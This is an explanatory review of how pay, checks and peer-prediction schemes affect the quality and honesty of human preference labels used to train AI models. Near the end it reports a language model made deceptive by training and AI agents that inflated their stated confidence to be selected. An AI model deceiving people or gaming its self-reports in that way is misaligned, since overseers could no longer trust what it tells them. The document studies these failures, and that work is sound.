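Burtch, Hong and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulating Online Reviews by Combining Financial Incentives and Social Norms*, compared paying customers for reviews with telling them how many others had written one. They randomly assigned 2,000 customers of a Chinese online children's clothing shop to five groups of 400. The payment was a coupon worth 10 yuan, about $1.50. The social norm was a line in a text message saying that 3,786 other buyers had reviewed the shop's products the month before.

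| Text message | Reviews | Length compared with a plain request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | No clear difference |
| Plain request | 27 | |
| Request and coupon | 73 | No clear difference |
| Request and norm | 41 | About 50% longer |
| Request, coupon and norm | 70 | About 50% longer |

The coupon brought in more reviews, and the norm made them longer. Two assistants who didn't know which message each customer had received judged the longer reviews more useful. With both the coupon and the norm, the shop got nearly as many reviews as with the coupon alone, and the reviews were longer.

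A second experiment asked about 1,200 Mechanical Turk workers to comment on a survey they had taken. An offer of 4 cents raised the number of responses from 66 to 95 in groups of about 200. The norm hardly changed the number of responses (69), but people who saw it wrote more than those who were offered money alone. Neither money nor the norm made comments noticeably more positive in either experiment. However, Burtch and colleagues found that paid reviews were more favourable in a large sample of Amazon reviews.

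Their results are weak evidence for crowding out. If payment had destroyed people's wish to be helpful, paid reviewers should have written less than those who were only asked. In both experiments, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Burtch and colleagues do cite a study of Best Buy, an American electronics chain, where reviews got shorter on average after the company began giving reward points worth about 50 cents. But the average could have fallen because payment attracted people who never write much, even if existing reviewers wrote as much as before.

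Burtch and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by waiting until workers had agreed to comment, then reminding some workers of the money and others of the norm. Everyone in these groups had seen the same offer, so a difference in comment length would have to come from a change in motivation. Those reminded of the money wrote somewhat less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

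A preference label has no length, so a developer can't spot a drop in effort as easily as a shop can when it gets a two-word review.

### Pay, quantity and quality in crowdwork

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) asked Mechanical Turk workers to put images into the correct order and varied the pay from nothing to about ten cents a task. Workers who were paid more completed more tasks but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, and workers at every pay level tended to feel they deserved a bit extra, so higher pay didn't feel generous enough to inspire more care.

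How workers were paid did matter. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, they did better and cost less when they were paid for each finished puzzle than when they were paid for each word they found. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found that bonuses for good work improved quality on tasks such as proofreading, where extra effort finds extra mistakes, but not on every task. Many preference labels also improve with effort. An annotator who checks the dates in two biographies will judge them better than one who skims, although another ten minutes may not help anyone decide which of two birthday poems is more charming.

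In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2013) had about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers mark cells in medical images, and varied only what they told the workers about the purpose. They told one group that these were tumour cells and that the labels would help medical researchers, told another nothing about the purpose, and told a third that the labels would be thrown away. Workers who were told they were helping researchers were more likely to take the job and labelled more images than those told nothing, though no more accurately. Workers who expected their labels to be thrown away labelled as many images as those told nothing, but less well.

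So being paid a few cents didn't entirely stop people from caring whether their work was useful. Annotators who never learn which model their labels train, or whether anyone used the labels, are in much the same position as the uninformed workers. Telling them more would take little effort, but judging by this experiment, it would probably get a developer more labels rather than better ones, unless its annotators currently suspect that nobody uses their work.

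### The case against relying on pay

Santy and colleagues believe that developers have the balance badly wrong. They think the usual way of collecting human data erodes people's intrinsic motivation, their interest in the task for its own sake, which makes the data worse. The published version of the paper has a more dramatic title, *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*.

Because "quality" means different things for different uses, they propose judging data by how natural it is, meaning how closely it reflects what people do when nobody is steering them. Wikipedia and Reddit do well by this standard without paying contributors. The standard makes sense for the text from which a model first learns language, but less so for preference labels. The most natural judgments of AI answers are the reactions of ordinary users, who rarely leave ratings and sometimes reward flattery. A developer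 that wants to know whether a legal answer is correct may do better with the less natural judgment of a lawyer paid to check it.

The claim that rewards can weaken intrinsic motivation rests on the drawing experiment and the two psychological explanations. The evidence that this can happen is good, but the researchers in 1973 chose children who already liked to draw. Few people would compare forty pairs of chatbot answers about tax for fun, and if an annotator's intrinsic motivation, w, starts at zero, payment cannot reduce it.

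Santy and colleagues then argue that annotators are caught in a vicious circle. Annotators start with some interest in the work as well as a wish to be paid. As the interest fades, developers raise pay and tighten controls to keep up quality, which makes the interest fade faster. Splitting the work into tiny repetitive tasks adds to the problem, because workers lose sight of its purpose. This circle is the crucial step in the argument and has the least support. Santy and colleagues infer the decline from theory and from research on other tasks. To test it, researchers would have to follow annotators over months and measure both their interest and the quality of their labels.

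One of the closer experiments had mixed results. Ballandies (2022), in *To incentivize or not*, had 132 people answer questions for a library over four days, choosing from a list of 274 questions. On the second and third days, some earned digital tokens, including one type that could be exchanged for money. Ballandies reports that the tokens crowded out intrinsic motivation. But information sharing improved in some respects even after the tokens stopped, the opposite of what happened with the children's drawings. The experiment was too short to show whether interest fades over months.

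The last step in the argument is that annotators who have lost interest take shortcuts, such as giving the task to a chatbot, and developers often can't tell. But pay per label rewards shortcuts even when the annotator was never interested in the work, so shortcuts are poor evidence that payment destroyed that interest.

Santy and colleagues recommend collecting data through activities people enjoy, especially games. They point to the ESP Game, whose players labelled millions of images for fun in the 2000s. But they concede that no such project in machine learning has lasted, and that a game may attract some groups more than others. OpenAssistant seems to have attracted mostly young men. Paying people lets a developer choose whose preferences it collects, which is a strong reason to keep paying even if raters lose some motivation.

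The argument applies better to people who already give feedback for free. A chatbot company that began to pay for thumbs-up clicks would be adding money to an existing motive, as Gneezy and Rustichini did when they paid pupils who were already volunteering to collect for charity. The company might lose some of its most conscientious raters and gain people who click for the money.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

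Soon after ChatGPT appeared, researchers noticed that crowdworkers were using it. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that the workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The group was small, and chatbots do this task very well. In a later study that year, the rate was about 30%, and it fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use a model and made copying text harder.

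More recently, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked people on Prolific, another site for paid research tasks, whether they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. About 34% said they had. The true share could be higher, since some people may not have admitted it.

All three figures concern writing, which takes much longer than choosing between two answers. An annotator has less time to save on a quick comparison, but could save plenty when comparing two long reports about contract law. A click also contains no telltale phrases, so this kind of use would be harder to detect.

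Annotators who ask a chatbot could do more damage than careless ones. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A. If 30% of annotators pick at random, A wins 57% of the labels. If that 30% instead ask the same chatbot and it always picks B, A's share falls to 42%. The fitted reward gap, which would be 0.4 in favour of A if every annotator gave their own preference, becomes 0.3 in favour of B. The reward model then learns to favour the chatbot's choice over the one most people prefer. The developer could have bought labels from the chatbot directly for much less, and would have known their source.

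### Who labels now, and for how much

Most of the experiments on pay and quality used anonymous crowdworkers who earned a few cents per task. Developers still hire crowdworkers, but many annotators now work by the hour, and some are specialists. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals to train and test AI models, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. At that rate, a comparison that takes 20 minutes costs about $28, so a developer has good reason to save specialists for questions that other annotators can't judge.

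Others earn far less. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that American contractors who rated answers from Google's AI products started at $16 an hour, or $21 if they had more specialised knowledge. In a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the Communications Workers of America, median pay was $15 an hour, and 86% worried about meeting their financial obligations. The union's survey may have attracted people with grievances, and Mercor has an interest in advertising high pay, so neither source gives a reliable average for annotators as a whole. Workers in poorer countries often earn even less.

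For people worried about paying their bills, money is probably the main reason to label, which leaves less intrinsic motivation for pay to crowd out. But short time limits can still prevent them from doing the work well. Some raters told the Guardian that the time allowed for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to about 15, and that they had to read, fact-check and rate long answers in that time. An hourly wage removes the reward for rushing, but a rater with half the time may have to rush anyway, even if they care about getting the answer right.

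## Checking the effort and honesty of paid raters

Whether a company pays annotators by the hour or by the label, it sees only their answers, not how much care they took. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (the company) wants careful work, which takes effort from the agent (the annotator). The agent decides how much effort to make, and only the agent knows how much that was.

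A company can't inspect preference labels as easily as it can inspect furniture, because two careful people may honestly disagree about which birthday poem is better. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues add that the company also can't judge an annotator by the finished model, since it trains the model on many people's labels mixed with AI-generated data.

### What careless labels do to the rewards

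Liu and colleagues, who treat inattentive labels as coin flips, write η (the Greek letter eta) for the probability that an annotator reads a comparison properly and reports a real preference. If a share p of careful readers would choose answer A, then A's share of the labels is

ηp + (1 - η) / 2

Suppose 90% of careful readers prefer A, and η, the share of ratings made carefully, is 0.6. If the other ratings are random, A's share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. The fitted reward gap then falls from 2.2 to about 1.05, less than half of the true difference.

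The fitted gap shrinks most for strong preferences. When η is 0.6, no answer can win more than 80% of the labels, even if every careful reader would choose it, and no fitted gap can exceed 1.4. The gap shrinks by about 40% for a true preference of 60% and by about 70% for a true preference of 99%. An answer with a dangerous mistake, which any careful reader would reject, could therefore look only moderately worse than a good one.

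*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) considers a milder form of carelessness that multiplies every gap by the same factor. With a factor of 0.6, the gap of 2.2 becomes 1.3, and 79% of the labels favour A. This probably describes skimming better than coin flips do, since a rater who skims will still notice a glaring mistake. Both kinds of carelessness leave the answers in the same order, but the rewards understate how much better the best ones are.

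### Comparing annotators with experts or with themselves

The usual way to check annotators is to have an expert relabel some of their comparisons and count the matches. If the expert would choose A with probability q, Liu and colleagues show that the annotator and the expert match with probability

(1 + cη) / 2, where c = 4 × (p - 1/2) × (q - 1/2)

The value of c depends on how clear the comparisons are. If 90% of people, experts included, prefer the same answer, c is 0.64. If only 60% do, c is 0.04, and even a perfectly careful annotator will match the expert only 52% of the time.

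The alternative that Liu and colleagues propose is to show annotators some comparisons twice and count how often they repeat their own answer. The formula is the same except that c becomes 1 - δ, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. With a δ of 0.02, the checks would produce these rates of agreement:

| Check | Always careful | Careful 60% of the time | Always flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
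| Expert, clear comparisons | 82% | 69% | 50% |
| Expert, close comparisons | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Same annotator, asked twice | 99% | 79% | 50% |

The number of checks a company needs for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to 1/c². On close comparisons, which are common in real preference data, it would need about 600 times as many expert checks as repeated questions. Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal test would take 100 to 500 expert checks per annotator for three of the four datasets they examined. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, experts could have to check several hundred of them for a weekly assessment. The company might as well hire the experts to do the labelling, though it would then need a way to check their work too.

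Asking twice also avoids penalising unusual tastes. An annotator who prefers terse answers when everyone else likes long ones will still make the same choice both times.

It can also miss careless work, because Liu and colleagues assume that careless annotators choose at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either will be perfectly consistent, and one who pastes both answers into a chatbot may be too. Swapping the order of the answers the second time would catch people who always click on the left, but it wouldn't catch either of these annotators. The formula also holds only if someone who read a comparison carefully the first time does so again. If annotators decided each time whether to read carefully, those who were careful 60% of the time would give the same answer twice in about 68% of cases, and the company would conclude that they were careful 36%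 of the time.

### A bonus or a sliding scale

The company then has to set pay according to the results of its checks. A binary contract offers a base wage plus a bonus for raters who pass enough checks. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed.

Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal contract, which the company could write only if it saw η directly. In their model, the annotator weighs the value of the pay against the effort, and the company weighs the value of careful labels against the pay. Annotators dislike risk, and each further improvement in care takes more effort than the last. They ask how quickly the company's result approaches the ideal as it checks more labels.

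If annotators' care were fixed, a pass mark's chance of giving a wrong verdict would fall exponentially with the number of checks, but annotators can adjust their care in response to the test. Suppose they never honestly change their minds, and they get a bonus for repeating at least 80% of their answers. An annotator with an η of 0.8 repeats 90% of answers on average, and one with an η of 0.7 repeats 85%. With 25 repeated questions, relaxing from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the risk of losing the bonus from about 3% to 16%. With 400, the risk is practically zero at 0.8 and still below 1% at 0.7, so the extra care adds almost nothing to the annotator's expected pay.

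As the test becomes more accurate, annotators can safely work closer to the pass mark. If the company raises the mark, annotators will again settle a little above it, where some will still lose the bonus through bad luck. They dislike that risk, so the company has to pay them more to accept it. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap between a binary contract and the ideal shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks.

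Under a linear contract, a little more care always raises expected pay by the same amount, and there is no pass mark beyond which a rater can ease off. Additional checks make luck matter less. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, and Liu and colleagues prove that no other kind of contract can achieve a faster rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 reduces the gap to about 25% of its former size under a linear contract and about 44% under a binary one.

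These results describe what happens as n grows large, so a company with 20 checks per annotator can't use them to choose a contract. A bonus is also easier to explain. To set either contract properly, the company would need to know how much annotators dislike effort and risk. The model also doesn't account for crowding out.

### Golden questions

Companies can also mix in golden questions, which are comparisons with a known answer. Liu and colleagues use their model to derive two rules for choosing them. Nearly every careful reader should agree on the answer, since an unexpected choice in a close comparison doesn't show that the annotator was careless. The questions should also resemble ordinary ones, or annotators will be careful only when they recognize a golden question.

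To find such questions cheaply, Liu and colleagues used an existing reward model to pick the comparisons it was most certain about. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded label in more than 90% of the tenth it was most certain about. The method is somewhat circular, because the model learned from earlier labels and could treat a mistake those labelers shared as the correct answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts filter the list before a company uses it.

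They then recruited 90 people through Prolific and asked each to pick the safer answer in nine comparisons, two of which were golden. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both golden questions right. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line identifying them as attention checks and giving the answer to select.

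| Type of golden question | Accuracy on ordinary questions, if both golden ones were right | Accuracy if at least one was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Announced | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The hidden questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than the announced questions did, as the model predicts. But there were only seven ordinary questions, so the hidden version's 4-point advantage is about 0.3 of a question per person, which could easily be due to chance. The announced questions were also flawed because Liu and colleagues chose the "correct" answers at random, so the added line could direct people to the less safe answer. In one version, annotators who saw a question about how to hurt a former partner on social media were told to select the answer that explained how. Someone who read everything and stuck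 to the original instruction would have failed the check.

The experiment can't show that bonuses make annotators more careful, because everyone was offered one. Testing that would have required a group who answered the same questions for a flat fee. The results show only which questions help a company recognise annotators who worked carefully.

Two golden questions are also too few for a real project. Someone who guesses at random has a 25% chance of getting both right, and someone with an η of 0.6 has a 64% chance. With 20 questions, the second person would get them all right only about 1% of the time. But a careful annotator who gets 1% of questions wrong would miss at least one of the 20 about 18% of the time, so the pass mark should allow for a mistake or two. Liu and colleagues recommend a few dozen golden questions, or up to a hundred, partly because annotators can exploit a small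 set.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) adapts the idea to ordinary users, whom nobody has vetted. It proposes showing them answers from two models, one known to be better, and using their choices to estimate how careful they are. Suppose careful users pick the better model's answer 80% of the time. A user who picks it 65% of the time would then have an estimated η of 0.5. But a careful user who likes the weaker model's style would also get a lower estimate.

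### Paying raters for what their ratings predict

Golden questions work only where a company already knows the answer. For matters of taste, it has to compare people with one another, as rating sites do with films and restaurants. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) suggested that such sites pay each buyer according to how well the buyer's report predicts a later buyer's. They developed this method, which they named peer prediction, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), published in *Management Science* in 2005. Resnick and Zeckhauser had also counted eBay's ratings.

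Miller and colleagues show that the simplest scheme, paying raters for agreeing with each other, can reward lying. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and a good product satisfies 85% of buyers while a poor one satisfies 45%. A bad experience should lower a buyer's estimate of the chance that the next buyer will be satisfied from 65% to 54%. Because that is still more than half, a buyer who is paid for agreement does better by reporting a good experience.

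Their solution is to treat each report as a forecast. If a buyer reports a good experience, the site calculates a 71% chance that the next buyer will too. If the buyer reports a bad one, it calculates a 54% chance. The buyer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to what the next buyer actually said. For the disappointed buyer, the expected scores are

honest: 0.54 × ln(0.54) + 0.46 × ln(0.46) = -0.69
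dishonest: 0.54 × ln(0.71) + 0.46 × ln(0.29) = -0.75

Honesty therefore pays better, even though the next buyer will probably disagree. The site can add a constant to every payment so that nobody owes money. Raters don't have to do this arithmetic, but they have to trust the site to do it correctly and other raters to be honest.

The site can also multiply the scores to make forming an opinion worthwhile. In this example, a rater who always reports a good experience without checking averages -0.656, and one who checks and reports honestly averages -0.632. Because the difference is so small, each point must be worth about $2.07 to cover 5 cents' worth of effort spent checking. The payment for reporting a good experience would then vary by nearly $1.90 depending on what the next buyer said. Annotators who want predictable pay would dislike that variation. Miller and colleagues suggest averaging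 the score over several other raters, which removes some of the luck.

They thought the method suited MovieLens or Amazon better than eBay. Every viewer sees the same film, but an eBay seller may treat one buyer well and cheat the next, so the two buyers' reports are less closely related. AI answers are more like films in this respect, because two annotators can read exactly the same text.

The method also requires the site to know how common good and poor products are and how often each satisfies people. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed this requirement by asking people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Answers that are more common than people predicted score highly. If people expect 20% to prefer the terse answer and 30% do, a preference for the terse answer earns a high score even though most people don't share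 it. People then do best by answering honestly, even if they know they are in the minority, but they have to make an extra prediction for every question.

### A version for comparisons

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents a form of peer prediction for pairwise comparisons. Each annotator judges only one pair and makes no predictions. The paper takes its payment formula from an earlier scheme for tasks that are all alike, and shows how to choose the right peers when the tasks are comparisons.

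Suppose there are three answers to the same prompt. Annotator i compares A with B, annotator j compares C with B, and annotator k compares C with A. Each label s is +1 if the annotator prefers the first answer named and -1 if they prefer the second. Annotator i receives

s_i·s_j - s_i·s_k

The product of two labels is +1 if they match and -1 if they don't, so the payment is 2 if i matches only j, -2 if i matches only k, and 0 if j and k gave the same label.

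If annotator i prefers A to B, this suggests that A is strong and B is weak. C is then more likely to beat B than to beat A, so j is more likely than k to give the label +1, which is also i's label. If i prefers B, then by the same reasoning j is more likely than k to give the label -1. Either way, an honest annotator can expect to match j more often than to match k.

If the chance of a match is m, the average product of two labels is m - (1 - m), or 2m - 1. The expected payment is therefore

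(2m_j - 1) - (2m_k - 1) = 2 × (m_j - m_k)

If rater i reports honestly and has a 70% chance of matching j and a 40% chance of matching k, i earns 0.6 on average. If i flips a coin instead, i matches each of them half the time and earns 0 on average. Reporting the opposite of their real preference earns i an average of -0.6.

The penalty for matching k stops annotators from profiting by agreeing without effort. If all annotators always chose the first answer named, every label would be +1 and everyone would earn 1 - 1 = 0. A scheme that paid only for agreement would give them all the full reward.

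A company using this method would need labels for all three pairs. Chen and colleagues calculate that this could require up to six times as many comparisons as the company would otherwise collect, though often fewer. The company would also have to add 2 to every payment so that no rater owed it money.

The researchers tested the formula on existing data from 249 people who had each ranked ten kinds of sushi. They derived comparisons from these rankings and calculated each person's average payment over 100 random draws. More than 75% of people would have received a positive payment for their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. People would also have earned less if they had answered at random while everyone else was honest.

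This was a simulation, so it doesn't show how people behave when money depends on their answers. Chen and colleagues also chose a group with similar tastes, mostly women of the same age range who had grown up in the same part of Japan. They report that the results held when they relaxed this selection. Even in the chosen group, as many as a quarter of people would have earned nothing or lost money for telling the truth.

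### When honest people disagree

Peer prediction treats labels as noisy readings of something that everyone perceives in roughly the same way. It assumes that annotators share beliefs about the likely quality of answers and treat their own preference as a clue to what others will prefer. These assumptions are plausible when annotators judge which answer has fewer factual errors, but less so when they judge which joke is funnier.

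An annotator who likes terse answers may know that most people don't. In the example above, she prefers B but expects the others to favour A, and she knows she can't infer their preferences from her own. An honest answer would match j 30% of the time and k 60% of the time, so she would earn -0.6. If she said she preferred A, she would earn 0.6. Like the employer who pays only for labels that match the majority, the scheme gives her a reason to hide her preference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the newest features while others care more about price and ease of use.

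One remedy is to compare people with others like themselves. Miller and colleagues suggested that a site estimate different types of rater from their past ratings and use these types in its forecasts. Chen and colleagues' version for social networks rewards people for matching a friend and penalises them for matching a stranger. They tried it on data from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm. For the question of whether someone listened to Lady Gaga, honest answers earned 0.37 on average and random ones almost nothing. An AI company rarely knows who its annotators' friends are, but it could group annotators by their earlier labels. Someone with a rare combination of tastes might still have no suitable peers.

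Annotators can also defeat the scheme by coordinating. Suppose they all pick the longer answer without reading. If C's length is between those of A and B, then i matches j but not k and earns 2, the maximum. Otherwise j and k give the same label and i earns 0. With answers of random lengths, C falls in the middle a third of the time, so the average payment is 0.67. Honest annotators, who have to read the answers, could earn that much only if their preferences never conflicted.

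Chen and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only strategies that depend on an annotator's own preference. They argue that more profitable arrangements would need complex coordination, but picking the longer answer is a simple habit that people could adopt without talking to each other. Using the same chatbot would have a similar effect. Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the peers at random after the reports are in, which makes secret agreements harder but doesn't help against a habit that everyone shares. Golden questions could catch it if the shorter answer is clearly better in some of them. A company would therefore benefit from combining golden questions with peer comparison.

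### Peer prediction between language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models themselves. It scores a model's answer by how much that answer helps a second model predict a third model's answer to the same question. If seeing the first answer raises the predicted probability of the third model's answer from 20% to 40%, the score is ln(0.4) - ln(0.2), or 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the score is -0.69. The reasoning is that someone who understands a problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while a misleading answer helps less in predicting what others will say.

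Qiu and colleagues used these scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, although the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. They also compared peer prediction with an AI judge that evaluates answers directly. The judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold.

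The original theory requires all participants to share the same beliefs, but models trained on different data may not share them. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied pool of models can make up for this, so that answering honestly is still approximately the best strategy. A greater danger may be models that are too similar. If they all learned the same popular misconception, their wrong answers would predict one another very well, just as labels do when annotators always pick the longer answer.

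In another 2026 experiment, paying for accuracy only partly offset the incentive to give a particular report. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* studied AI agents that reported how confident they were in their work. When the system selected the most confident agents, their reported confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral condition, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Adding a payment for accurate confidence, much like Miller and colleagues' scores, reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

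### Raters who want to steer the model

Human raters may also want something other than payment. An annotator with strong political views might label carefully but dishonestly to change what the model says. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that people have an incentive to misreport once they understand how a developer combines their labels. With standard methods, an answer's reward depends on how it compares with all the others, so an annotator who wants answer A to get the highest reward has a reason to label even a poor answer as better than B, A's main rival.

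In theory, a single strategic labeler can make some existing methods produce an almost arbitrarily bad model. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their example, the labeler gains more influence over the features that matter by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k labelers, any strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the greatest possible average benefit, or a tenth if there are ten labelers. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers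 letting a randomly chosen person's preferences decide. That person has no reason to lie, but everyone else's preferences are ignored.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by assuming that a model's features can vary independently, and by using the median of the labelers' preferences rather than the mean. Suppose five labelers want the reward for brevity to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Both the mean and the median are 0.5. If the last labeler exaggerates, making choices that imply a preference of 2.3, the mean rises to the 0.8 that labeler wanted, while the median stays at 0.5. The full method, which also allows for uncertainty in the estimates, leaves labelers with very little to gain from misreporting, and its results approach the best possible as the numbers of labelers and labels grow.

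These are worst cases. Paid annotators are probably tired more often than they are deliberately dishonest, and each supplies only a small part of a large dataset. An AI developer's employee who votes on Arena has a clearer motive to vote dishonestly, and Arena can't discourage them by withholding payment because it doesn't pay for votes.

A site can still give less weight to people who prove unreliable. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) presents a method that adjusts each worker's weight according to the accuracy of their past reports, and proves that workers who want influence do best by reporting honestly. Over T rounds, the total error grows in proportion to √T, so a hundred times as many rounds produce only ten times as much error. Under the usual methods, including the median, the error can grow in proportion to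 T.

The method works only if the correct answer becomes known later. Hao and Duan's main example is an app that asks drivers whether a road is congested and eventually receives data from detectors in the pavement. A developer could use the method for ratings of forecasts or computer programs, but not for matters of taste.
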